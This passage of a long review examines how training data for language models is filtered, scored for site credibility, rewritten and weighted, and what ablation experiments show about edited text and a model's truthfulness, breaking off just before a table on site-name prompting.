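where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference corpus and on the web. The score depends on the ratio between the two. Suppose ordinary news reports make up 4 percent of the reference corpus and 2 percent of the web, while science explainers make up 1 percent of the reference corpus and 0.1 percent of the web. The news reports score 0.67 and the explainers 0.91, although the reference corpus contains four times as many news reports. Under GPT-3's rule, the filter would keep about 8 percent of the news reports and 46 percent of the explainers.

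Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small models on text filtered with increasing strictness. The models improved on a benchmark of school science questions, but beyond a certain point they usually got worse at predicting the reference text itself. With two of the reference corpora, the strictest filter left them worse at predicting it than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter had favored the part of the reference corpus that was least like the web.

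They also proposed a test of whether a filter's ranking measures quality. A model trained on cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on that dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words. It didn't hold for the filter's ranking, which they concluded was closer to "stylistic or domain similarity". They still recommend such filters for removing bad text on a large scale.

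Their definition of quality doesn't include accuracy either. Shuffled text is hard to learn from because it has lost its grammar, but a sentence with the wrong year is still grammatical, so a corpus could pass their test and be full of false statements.

### Instructions that mention truth

Developers who use a language model to grade text can ask it to judge accuracy. The grading instructions in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) list misinformation as a mark of low quality, along with spam and marketing. A Llama model graded sample documents from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier learned to sort the rest. The developers compared this filter with three others by training models on the filtered text and measuring their benchmark scores, and two of the others did slightly better. Those scores don't show whether the filter removed any misinformation.

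Essential-Web, a large public corpus from 2025, labels each document separately for several attributes, including technical correctness. This is better than a single grade because a developer can select text that is correct even if it is badly written. But a language model assigns the label by reading the document, without checking sources as a fact-checker would. The model can recognize a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, such as a wrong formula in a physics lesson, but it is much less useful for obscure facts. If it learned about le Carré's father from ten documents, three of them wrong, it can't reliably correct an eleventh.

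### Ratings for whole websites

A different approach is to judge the publisher. Media Bias/Fact Check and similar organizations have rated thousands of websites. If software could extend their ratings to the rest of the web, a developer could remove or downweight the least reliable sites.

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, trained programs on Common Crawl data to predict a website's credibility from its text, its links and how both changed over time. For each month, they mapped at least 45 million websites and about a billion links between them, and collected text from the pages. As the right answers, they used expert ratings of 11,520 sites, combined from six sources into a single score from 0 to 1.

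Guessing the average for every site gives a typical error of 0.167. The programs reduced this to 0.128 with links alone, 0.118 with text alone and 0.111 with both. Averaging three months of data brought it to 0.107, about a third below the error from guessing. A site that the experts rated 0.6 would typically get a prediction of about 0.5 or 0.7, though the worst prediction was off by more than half the scale. This might be good enough for a developer who wants to reduce the weight of bad sites on average, but it would be a poor basis for banning a particular site.

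Kondrup and colleagues also report 85 percent accuracy at sorting sites into credible and not credible. That figure is weak evidence about detecting misinformation, because about 650,000 of the 662,575 labeled sites came from collections made to detect phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Fewer than 5,000 came from lists about misinformation. A program trained only on those lists got 47.1 percent right on the full test, which is worse than giving every site the same answer.

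Even 85 percent accuracy would produce many false flags on the real web, where the proportions of reliable and unreliable sites are different. Suppose 5 percent of sites are unreliable and the program judges 85 percent of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag 4.25 percent of all sites and wrongly flag 14.25 percent, so more than three quarters of the flagged sites would be reliable.

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) takes a simpler approach and lists 2,672 websites, nearly all with known problems. It merges two existing lists and scores each site mainly by its category, such as "fake" or "mixed". The site's age, its popularity and the number of its claims that fact-checkers have reviewed can also change the score. Google's security service flagged only two of the sites as dangerous, which is further evidence that phishing and misinformation are separate problems.

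The extra signals in CRED-1 add little. Fact-checkers had reviewed claims from only 67 of the sites, or 2.5 percent. Older sites get a higher score, although the median site on this list of bad sites is 14 years old. Loth and colleagues conclude that age is a weak sign of misinformation, and they report no test of the scores' accuracy. They also warn that a site's absence from the list doesn't mean it is reliable, so the list would give a developer no information about almost all of the web.

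### Choosing the raters

One objection to credibility scores is that someone still has to choose the raters. One of CRED-1's two source lists consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated poorly. The same organization supplied the ratings for the test of the GPT-3 filter on news outlets and for the study of which sites block AI crawlers. If its judgments lean politically, so will everything based on them. Combining six raters, as CrediBench does, makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. But raters may agree because they share assumptions or have read each other's work.

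The objection applies just as much to the other filters. OpenAI chose Wikipedia, books and links from Reddit. The makers of DCLM chose the voters on a Reddit forum and a chatbot's answers, and the makers of FineWeb-Edu chose Llama 3. Gururangan and colleagues argue that selecting text always involves judging whose language is valuable, and that developers should explain their judgments. The owner of a website can at least look up a public rating and dispute it. A classifier's score comes from thousands of small weights on words and phrases, and the owner of a rejected page will probably never learn that the page was scored.

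Experts have rated only about one in 4,000 of the sites in CrediBench, and most of the rated sites are news sites. Scores for the rest are predicted from text and links, so writing style can again affect them. A rating also covers a whole site, including any pages that nobody checked.

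## Training experiments that add or remove edited text

Researchers could test directly whether edited text makes a better model by running an ablation, in which they train otherwise matched models with and without one ingredient. Ideally, the two corpora would cover the same subjects in the same genres and differ only in whether they had been edited. For instance, one model could learn from reporters' drafts and another from the printed articles. Nobody seems to have run that experiment. Researchers have instead added or removed whole sources, such as newspapers, books or Wikipedia, which differ from ordinary web pages in subject, length and style as well as in editing.

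### Norwegian books and newspapers

The closest thing to a direct test came out of a copyright dispute. In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organizations complained to the government that AI developers were using their books and articles, and asked for compensation. The culture ministry told the National Library to find out how much this material helps in training a language model. The library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 percent of the country's newspapers. It worked with two universities, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

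They built two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words, mostly from web pages, with some computer code, government reports, Wikipedia, and books and newspapers that the library could use freely. The extended corpus had 82.1 billion words and included the publishers' restricted books (18.1 billion words) and newspapers (9.1 billion). From these they trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

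- Four models learned from the base or the extended corpus. Two of them started from scratch and two from Mistral 7B, an existing model that had learned mainly from English.
- Nine models took the from-scratch base model and trained it for 10,000 more steps on one part of the publishers' text, such as newspapers alone.
- Four models were copies of the first four with further training on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers.

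The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped these into nine skills, scored each skill from 0 to 100 and added the scores. The table shows the totals for six of the models trained from scratch, along with their scores for four of the nine skills.

| Model | Total | Change from base | Norwegian language | Translation | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
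| Base | 414.0 | | 38.3 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 53.5 |
| Extended | 441.8 | +6.73% | 47.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 51.0 |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.37% | 58.2 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| Base, then nonfiction books | 427.4 | +3.22% | 52.5 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
| Base, then fiction books | 408.2 | −1.40% | 41.2 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 48.0 |
| Base, then instructions | 445.4 | +7.6% | 53.5 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |

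The gain from newspapers came from two skills. The model improved by 20 points on Norwegian language, which covers commas, grammar correction and idioms, and by 11 on translation. Its scores on the other seven skills fell by a combined 5 points, leaving a total gain of 26. Copy editors routinely correct commas and grammar, so the model may well have learned from their work on the newspapers. Its world knowledge hardly changed after training on nine billion words of news.

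The last row of the table makes even the language gain harder to interpret. Training on fewer than 5,000 instructions raised the base model's scores on the same two skills by 15 and 17 points, and brought its total above the newspaper model's. So few examples can't teach a model Norwegian. The base model probably already had much of the ability and needed training to give answers in the expected form. Newspapers may have helped partly in the same way.

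The extra training steps may also explain some of the 6.37 percent. The newspaper model trained for about 16 percent longer than the base model, and the study had no control model that trained for those 10,000 steps on more of the base corpus. The fiction model is a partial substitute. It had the same number of extra steps and got worse, so extra training can't explain why newspapers did better than fiction.

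The extended model was trained for the same number of steps as the base model but on twice as much text, so training covered its corpus about twice, compared with about three times for the base model. Along with the publishers' text, de la Rosa and colleagues added more foreign web pages, Wikipedia articles and code to keep the balance between languages. These make up about 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words, or 35 percent.

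A third worry is that some tests resemble news. The sentiment test uses professional reviews, and the summarization test uses Norwegian news articles. The resemblance doesn't seem to explain much. The newspaper model gained 7 points on the reviews, but the nonfiction model gained almost as much, and the newspaper model was 3 points worse than the base model at summarizing news.

The results for books are hard to reconcile with the idea that editing is what matters. Norwegian publishers presumably edit novels about as carefully as nonfiction, yet adding nonfiction raised the total score and adding fiction lowered it. De la Rosa and colleagues write that only fiction lowered the score, though their detailed results also put translated books about 1 percent below the baseline. Fiction and nonfiction differ mostly in genre, and the tests included little that a novel would help with. The model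 trained with added fiction did, however, produce the most varied prose.

These results don't show that edited text made the models more truthful. The study published a single score that combined a test of social bias with NorTruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On that score, the newspaper and fiction models each fell by 5.5 points, while the nonfiction model rose by 3. Among the models that started from Mistral, the extended one scored 3.4 points higher than the base one, but among those trained from scratch, the base one scored higher. The original Mistral scored 64.9, higher than all 17 Norwegian models. These inconsistent differences may be mostly noise. Even without noise, the combined score would be a poor measure of truthfulness because it includes social bias.

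Adding publishers' text also made much less difference when the model had already been trained extensively. When training started from Mistral, the extended model's total was only 0.6 percent above the base model's. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may matter more than its quality, or that Mistral had already been trained on similar books and articles.

The project ended with one more ablation, which was unplanned. After hearing the results, some rights holders wanted to renegotiate the terms on which the library had used their newspapers in the base corpus. The researchers removed the affected articles, about a billion words, and trained new models to release in place of the old ones. The new models performed about as well as the originals.

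### Corpora without the usual good sources

Other researchers have asked whether a model needs selected sources at all. The developers of Falcon, a family of models from Abu Dhabi, built a corpus called RefinedWeb by filtering Common Crawl and removing duplicates, without adding the sources that developers usually include for quality. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that models trained on this text matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models on standard tests, although the GPT-3 models were also trained on books and Wikipedia. In smaller trials, with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the developers also compared RefinedWeb with the Pile, a well-known public collection of selected sources. They concluded that well-filtered web text alone can match selected sources.

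This is good evidence that developers don't need a separate supply of books to get high test scores. It is much weaker evidence about editing, because removing the selected sources still leaves edited text in the data. A filter that removes spam and broken pages will keep most of the newspaper articles in Common Crawl. The developers also used selected sources for 16 percent of the final training mix, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

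Developers' judgment of which sources are good can also be a poor guide to weighting them. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on English text that included web pages, news, books and scientific writing. In one version they weighted each source by hand, according to how good it seemed. In another they spread the weight as evenly as possible without repeating any source. The even version averaged 67.1 percent on six tests, and the hand-weighted version averaged 65.9 percent.

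In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta measured the value of each source more directly by leaving out one at a time. They trained small models on a set of good sources, drawing equally from each so that the largest would not dominate. Then they measured how well each model predicted three collections of probe text, on general knowledge, mathematics and code. The value of source j is

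Δⱼ = loss without j − loss with j,

so a positive number means that the source helped.

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier chose for educational value, did the most harm in all three areas. Leaving out Wikipedia made little difference to mathematics or code. Zhao and colleagues still consider Wikipedia necessary as a reliable source of facts, and they attribute FineWeb-Edu's success to the breadth of the web.

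But the probe text favored FineWeb-Edu. Zhao and colleagues first used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to keep only documents that scored above 4 out of 5, and the knowledge probe included documents from FineWeb-Edu itself, along with some from Wikipedia. A model that has never seen FineWeb-Edu will be worse at predicting text that the same classifier picked. Also, the loss falls whenever a model predicts the probe text better, whether or not that text is accurate.

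### Wikipedias without enough editors

Experiments like these treat Wikipedia as a single source of good text. That is reasonable for the English edition, which has thousands of active volunteers, but Wikipedia has more than 340 other editions. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) examined all of them in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, using tools that developers normally use on raw web pages. They removed text in the wrong script, such as English passages in the Cherokee edition, and articles that were copies or near-copies of others.

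This removed 29 percent of the articles and 12 percent of the characters. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60 percent of its articles, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Bots, programs that fill in a template thousands of times with different place names and population figures, wrote much of the rest. They wrote an estimated 99 percent of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and 68 percent of those in Swedish.

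Tatariya and colleagues then trained two small models in each of 50 languages, one on the full edition and one on the cleaned text, and tested how well they sorted texts by topic. In most languages, the two models scored about the same. Removing articles improved the Cebuano model's score by 12 percent but lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose full edition had only 13,000 articles. Models trained on equally small random samples of each edition generally did worse than those trained on the cleaned text, so the removed articles had been less useful than average.

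Wikipedia's rules have little effect in an edition where nobody applies them. But small editions aren't necessarily bad. Of the languages with the fewest resources for building language technology, 113 had editions in the cleanest group, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated volunteers. Their method finds only duplicate text and text in the wrong script, and a bot-written article can give correct population figures, so the experiment is more about useless text than false text.

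### Prominent websites

If nobody can tell which websites have editors, a developer might use prominence as a substitute. Search engines judge a site's prominence partly by links, and a developer could choose training text the same way. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) tested this in *Hubs or Fringes* with a method called WebGraphMix.

They took a map of 13.9 million web hosts, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the 440 million links between them, and calculated how central each host is. Their most successful measure was betweenness. For a host v, it is

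c(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t),

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from host s to host t by following links, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts. A host scores highly if it connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart. Every page takes the score of its host.

They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each and gave them 23 tests:

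| How the pages were chosen | Average of all tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| From central hosts only | not the best mix | 33.9% |
| From peripheral hosts only | not the best mix | 35.4% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| By a stand-in for PageRank | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| By the DCLM quality filter | 42.3% | 38.9% |
| By the filter and centrality together | 43.8% | 39.7% |

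PageRank, Google's founders' formula for ranking search results, gives a page more credit for links from pages that many others link to. The version that Badoni and colleagues tested did no better than choosing at random. Pages from central hosts made the model slightly worse on factual knowledge, and pages from peripheral hosts made it slightly better. An even mix of the two did best among the methods that used links alone. In models a third of the size, however, the best mix was a quarter central, by a different measure of centrality, and beat random choice by only 0.1 points.

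The list of central hosts shows why prominence is a poor stand-in for editorial authority. Facebook comes first, with a score about eight times that of the English Wikipedia, and Google, YouTube and LinkedIn are also near the top. A restaurant links to Facebook because it has a page there, so the link isn't evidence of whether anyone checks what other people post. Each host also has one score for all its pages, so careful and careless posts on Facebook count as equally central.

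The periphery is just as mixed. Badoni and colleagues' examples include a dance-film company, workshop material on sex education, creative writing, and a small site with health advice for travelers. The person who runs a sex-education workshop probably knows the subject well, but nobody can tell from the links whether the travel advice is any good. Peripheral pages may help with factual knowledge because they cover subjects that the big platforms don't, in which case they need not be more accurate than the platforms' pages.

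### Crawls from different years

If the web has become worse training text as editing declined, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on older ones. Hugging Face ran this comparison for *FineWeb*, an online companion to *The FineWeb Datasets*, by training two models on each of 96 Common Crawl releases. Each of the 192 models had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens of text.

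Some crawls produced far worse models than others. Hugging Face checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but found no convincing explanation. The latest crawls, from 2023 and 2024, were among the good ones, even though they contained more of the phrases that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency of these phrases had been stable until the spring of 2023, then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that machine-written text had not done drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger models.

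These results count against a simple decline, but they are still compatible with a gradual one. A crawl collects whatever is online at the time, so one from 2023 includes pages written ten years earlier. Comparing crawls is therefore only a rough way to compare years of writing. The crawls also go back only to 2013, after many of the cuts to copy desks. They can also differ for many reasons unrelated to editing, such as a change in which sites the crawler visits.

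Two experiments with duplicates suggest that age makes some difference, though their results are hard to reconcile. When Parmar and colleagues removed near-copies of documents, keeping the oldest copy gave an average test score of 60.5 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for keeping the newest and 60.0 percent for choosing at random. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, keeping the newest copies removed about 90 percent of the text in a crawl from 2013, because the same text turned up again in later crawls. A model trained on the remaining 10 percent did worse than one trained on the removed text, and the remaining text had more advertisements and lists of keywords.

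Text that people keep online or copy for years therefore seems to be better than text that appears once and vanishes. This is a weak form of selection after publication. It would remove an old advertisement, but a personal website could still give the wrong year for the election in which le Carré's father stood, and the error could remain there for decades.

### Rewriting by machine

Developers have begun to rewrite training text as well as select it. A language model takes a badly written page and produces a cleaner version with the same content, much as a copy editor would. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) called their version WRAP. They had a small Mistral model rewrite pages from C4, up to 300 tokens at a time because longer passages tended to lose information. They prompted it to paraphrase the text in high-quality English, like the sentences on Wikipedia. With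 other prompts, they had it write questions and answers, or use language simple enough for a toddler. They then trained models on the rewritten text, usually mixed half and half with the originals.

The instructions did not ask Mistral to check anything, and neither did those in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), which extended the method. One of the later paper's instructions asks for "very terse and abstruse language that only an erudite scholar will understand". A page that gives the wrong year for an election would still give the wrong year after this rephrasing. A copy editor who did only this would improve the language but not the reliability of the text.

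Yet the models trained on rewritten text scored better on truthfulness. Maini and colleagues tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, the English original of the Norwegian test about misconceptions. A model trained on half of C4 scored 34.1, and one trained on a rewritten version of the same amount scored 44.0. That test accounts for about 60 percent of the average improvement across the eight general tests in their comparison.

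The rewriting was supposed to leave the facts alone, so most of this gain probably came from style. A model that has read calmer, more encyclopedic text may be less likely to answer a question about a superstition by repeating it. Mistral, which had been further trained to give helpful answers, may also have omitted or corrected some false claims. Comparing a sample of false claims before and after rewriting would show whether it did.

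In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) come close to such a comparison. They trained a small rewriting model by rewarding it for better writing and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. On 30,000 documents, they counted how many of the original's key points each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported about 95 percent of the points and omitted far fewer than WRAP's did. Models trained on a mix of original pages and RePro's rewrites also did better on 22 tests than models trained on the originals alone. With the largest models, which had 2.8 billion parameters, WRAP's rewriting lowered the score from 35.4 to 34.0.

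Faithfulness in this sense means agreement with the page, even where the page is wrong, so a perfectly faithful rewriting model preserves every false claim. If a page says le Carré's father stood for election in 1951 and the model corrects the year to 1950, the change would count as a contradiction.

An unfaithful one could do better or worse. Suppose it corrects a fraction c of the wrong years and spoils a fraction e of the right ones. With seven right pages and three wrong ones, the wrong share after rewriting is

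0.3(1 − c) + 0.7e,

which is below 0.3 only if c is more than about 2.3 times e. A model that corrects 10 percent of the errors and spoils 5 percent of the correct years would leave the text slightly worse, with 30.5 percent wrong. The rarer the errors, the harder this gets, because there are more correct statements to spoil.

Rewriting text to read like Wikipedia can also remove the differences in style that help a model distinguish a careful profile from a hurried blog post. Keeping the originals in the training mix, as WRAP does, preserves some of those differences.

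This kind of rewriting is now routine in some large training projects. Nvidia sorts web pages with several quality classifiers and has language models rephrase many of the better ones, following the recipe in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). For a later model, it also translated pages from nine languages into English. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports more than 2.5 trillion new tokens of selected or generated text from Common Crawl. That is too much for editors to read in full, and the developers noticed only after training had begun that the classifiers had given high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations.

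### Test scores and reliability

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers judge text by a model's average score on a set of standard tests, called benchmarks, which they choose largely for convenience. For FineWeb, researchers wanted tests on which small models beat guessing, improve steadily during training, and score about the same when trained on different samples of the same text. They chose eight, mainly about common sense and school subjects, and none measures truthfulness. They acknowledge that academic tests may not reflect how people use these models.

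Text can raise such scores because it resembles the tests. FineWeb-Edu, whose grading instructions favor school material, raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Stricter grading raised scores on knowledge tests further but lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense. Similarly, in experiments by Parmar and colleagues, selecting web pages that resembled Wikipedia and books raised the average score slightly, from 54.3 to 54.7 percent, while selecting pages that resembled scientific papers lowered it to 53.7. Scientific papers help less with questions about everyday life, though they are hardly less reliable than the average web page.

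Even a test of facts can miss an improvement in reliability. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model scores a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If seven of ten training pages correctly date an event to 1950, three give the same wrong year, and the model's probabilities match those proportions, it gets the question right. If a copy editor had corrected two of the three wrong pages, the probability of the wrong year would fall from 30 to 10 percent, but the score would stay the same. A chatbot that samples its answers from these probabilities would, however, give the wrong year a third as often. To detect the effect of the editing, researchers would have to ask about facts on which the training pages conflict and record the probability of each answer.

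## Experiments on how models learn which sources to trust

When documents in a corpus disagree about a fact, a model might simply reproduce the majority version. Edited text would then help only by changing how many documents support each version, and most corpora probably contain too little of it to make much difference. But a model might also learn that some kinds of document are usually right, and use the surrounding words to identify them. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with invented facts and small models.

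### One claim in a thousand documents

Suppose 1,000 documents contain some version of a claim, and editors handled 50 of them. The version is right in 90 percent of the edited documents and 40 percent of the other 950.

| Documents | Number | Right version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Unedited | 950 | 380 | 570 |
| All | 1,000 | 425 | 575 |

A model that ignores the source has the lowest loss when it gives the right version a probability of 42.5 percent, so its most likely answer is wrong. A model that recognizes edited prose has the lowest loss when it gives the right version a probability of 90 percent in an edited document and 40 percent elsewhere. This second model has learned both versions, and the one it will probably produce depends on the text before the claim.

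Training only slightly favors the model that recognizes edited prose. The average loss at that point is 0.984 bits for the model that ignores the source and 0.946 bits for the one that uses it, a saving of about 4 percent. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 50 edited documents. The saving is tiny for one claim, but the same signs of editing would help with thousands of others.

A user's question may not look much like either kind of document. If the model gives a probability of w to being in edited text, the probability of the right version is

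P(right) = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w).

When w is 5 percent, the share of documents that are edited, this again comes to 42.5 percent. The right version becomes more likely than the wrong one only when w is above 20 percent. Wording a question like an encyclopedia entry might raise w that far, while wording it like an angry forum post might not.

If developers repeated the edited documents eight times as often as the others, which is close to how heavily GPT-3's training weighted Wikipedia, even the model that ignores the source would assign the right version a probability of 54.8 percent.

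### Why truth might help prediction

The example assumes that a model can recognize edited prose. A model could also get a cue from the claims themselves, if a document that gets one thing wrong is more likely to get the next thing wrong. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If it holds, a model that detected a false statement could lower its loss by predicting more of them.

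They tested the idea on very small models trained on made-up facts. Each training example paired two subjects with one attribute each, such as a person and a nationality. In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If the number of possible attributes is large, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

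bits on the second attribute. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true. When 99 percent are true it is only 0.08 bits, but the models still learned the distinction.

A one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. A simple classifier could begin to tell true examples from false ones using the model's internal numbers only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer when the first statement was false.

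Ravfogel and colleagues saw similar behavior in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. This result fits the hypothesis, though the model might also have been continuing the pattern in the prompt.

Their evidence that false statements cluster in real documents is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 articles with labels on each event, 2.1 percent of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. The event in "the mayor did not resign" would be labeled false even if the sentence were accurate. So the figure probably shows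 that denials cluster, and it may not be evidence about mistakes at all.

"Truth" also has a narrow meaning in the experiment, where the true attribute for a subject is the most common one. In the example of the thousand documents, the most common version is wrong, so a model that learned truth in this way might treat the 45 correct edited documents as unreliable.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

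Correct documents agree with each other, which should give them an advantage that doesn't depend on style. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this helps. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved twice, once correctly and once with an error. A model that only reproduced frequencies would therefore assign equal probability to the correct and incorrect solutions.

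When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59.0 percent of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the right answer. In a similar experiment with four random errors for every correct solution, a model following frequency alone would have given the right answer 20 percent. The tested model gave it 36 percent, or about 31 percent when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

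These percentages account for every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. Earlier researchers usually compared the right answer with a single wrong one, which makes the model look better than it is. Suppose five documents say that le Carré's father stood for Parliament in 1950 and five others each give a different wrong year. A model that copies the frequencies gives 1950 a probability of 50 percent and each wrong year 10 percent. The right answer then wins every one-to-one comparison, even though the model has no preference for the truth. On Krestnikov's problems, the right answer beat a single wrong one 87.4 percent of the time.

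The right answer lost its advantage when the errors agreed with each other. Krestnikov trained other models on text in which the wrong solutions all followed one false rule. At 86 million parameters, the models preferred the right answer in 48.8 percent of comparisons, slightly below 50 mostly because of the length of the answers. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models preferred it in 72 percent of comparisons, and when it supplied 80 percent, they preferred it in 90 percent. Similarly, in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, models showed no preference for the real names when every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo" in half of the text. However, the models preferred the right answer in 55.6 percent of comparisons with one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

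Errors on the web are scattered when people misremember a fact and consistent when they copy a mistake. The wrong story about Lidl's whisky was copied across dozens of websites. An editor who stops such a story at the first publisher prevents the kind of error that these models didn't correct by themselves.

It is unclear how far the results for random errors apply to ordinary facts. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from correct solutions and use them to work out other answers, but facts such as the name of a novelist's father and the year of an election share no such rule. Krestnikov tried to measure the same preference using names in Wikipedia paragraphs, but the attempt failed because even a model trained only on correct text gave most of its probability to the roughly 2,800 possible wrong names.

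### Tags that mark a reliable source

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested source reliability more directly. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. They introduced each alias with a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source.

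The training had two stages:

1. The model read definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. If the tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the other tag never agreed with them.
2. The model read definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them. All these definitions were correct.

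Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs with different random tags. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it was less likely to use definitions from the unreliable source when it answered questions.

Frequency can't explain this result, because in the second stage both tags had equally many definitions, of equal quality. The tags differed only in how reliable they had been in the first stage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them.

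When one tag marked definitions that were right 95 percent of the time and the other marked definitions that were wrong 95 percent of the time, the model relied on the tags too much. It absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few correct ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A model that treated newspapers this way would readily learn their mistakes.

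Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly who an alias stood for. Unexpectedly, it did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen before. They could not explain this, though the model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

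The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It mostly disappeared unless the person's name came at the end of the definition. Facts on the web can be worded in any order, and their sources seldom have a tag that is always right or always wrong.

### Junk text and web addresses

A web address could serve as a tag. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this idea with invented biographies. The useful eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, each of whom appeared 100 times during training. The other seven eighths, which they called junk, described people drawn from a set of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared twice. They measured how much the model had stored about the people in the useful part.

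| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | baseline |
| With junk | 100 | up to 20-fold |
| With junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| With junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| With junk, and a marker on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| With junk, and a marker on useful text | 300 | none |

The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a web page could have the same effect, and that a model would learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

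All the biographies described imaginary people, however, so the junk was no less accurate than the useful text. It was junk because its facts almost never came up again, so learning them didn't help the model predict anything else. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced it with text about only 1,000 people, repeated endlessly, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. The marker therefore identified sources whose facts recur, which could include sources that repeat a popular falsehood. The experiment also suggests that unedited text could do harm even when it is accurate, by crowding out facts that appear less often.

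*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a training method that uses real web pages and their addresses. For the first 90 percent of training, each document starts with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10 percent leaves out the name so that the model will also work without it.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the addresses raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training the ordinary model on the extra text raised it to 37.8. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, although they found gains with four model sizes and three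 corpora.

They then replaced each site's address with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia, for example, carried the same meaningless code. The average score stayed at 56.7 percent. The model therefore didn't need the sites' names or information about them from other pages, only a label showing which documents came from the same site.

This could mean that the model learned each site's reliability from its pages, as in the experiment with tags. But labels that described only a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6 percent, and a topic gives little evidence of whether anyone checked the text. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may give more weight to useful groups of documents, or that grouping may just help it organize what it reads. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

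The addresses also gave users some control over the finished model. Gao and colleagues put the name of a site in front of test questions and compared the scores:

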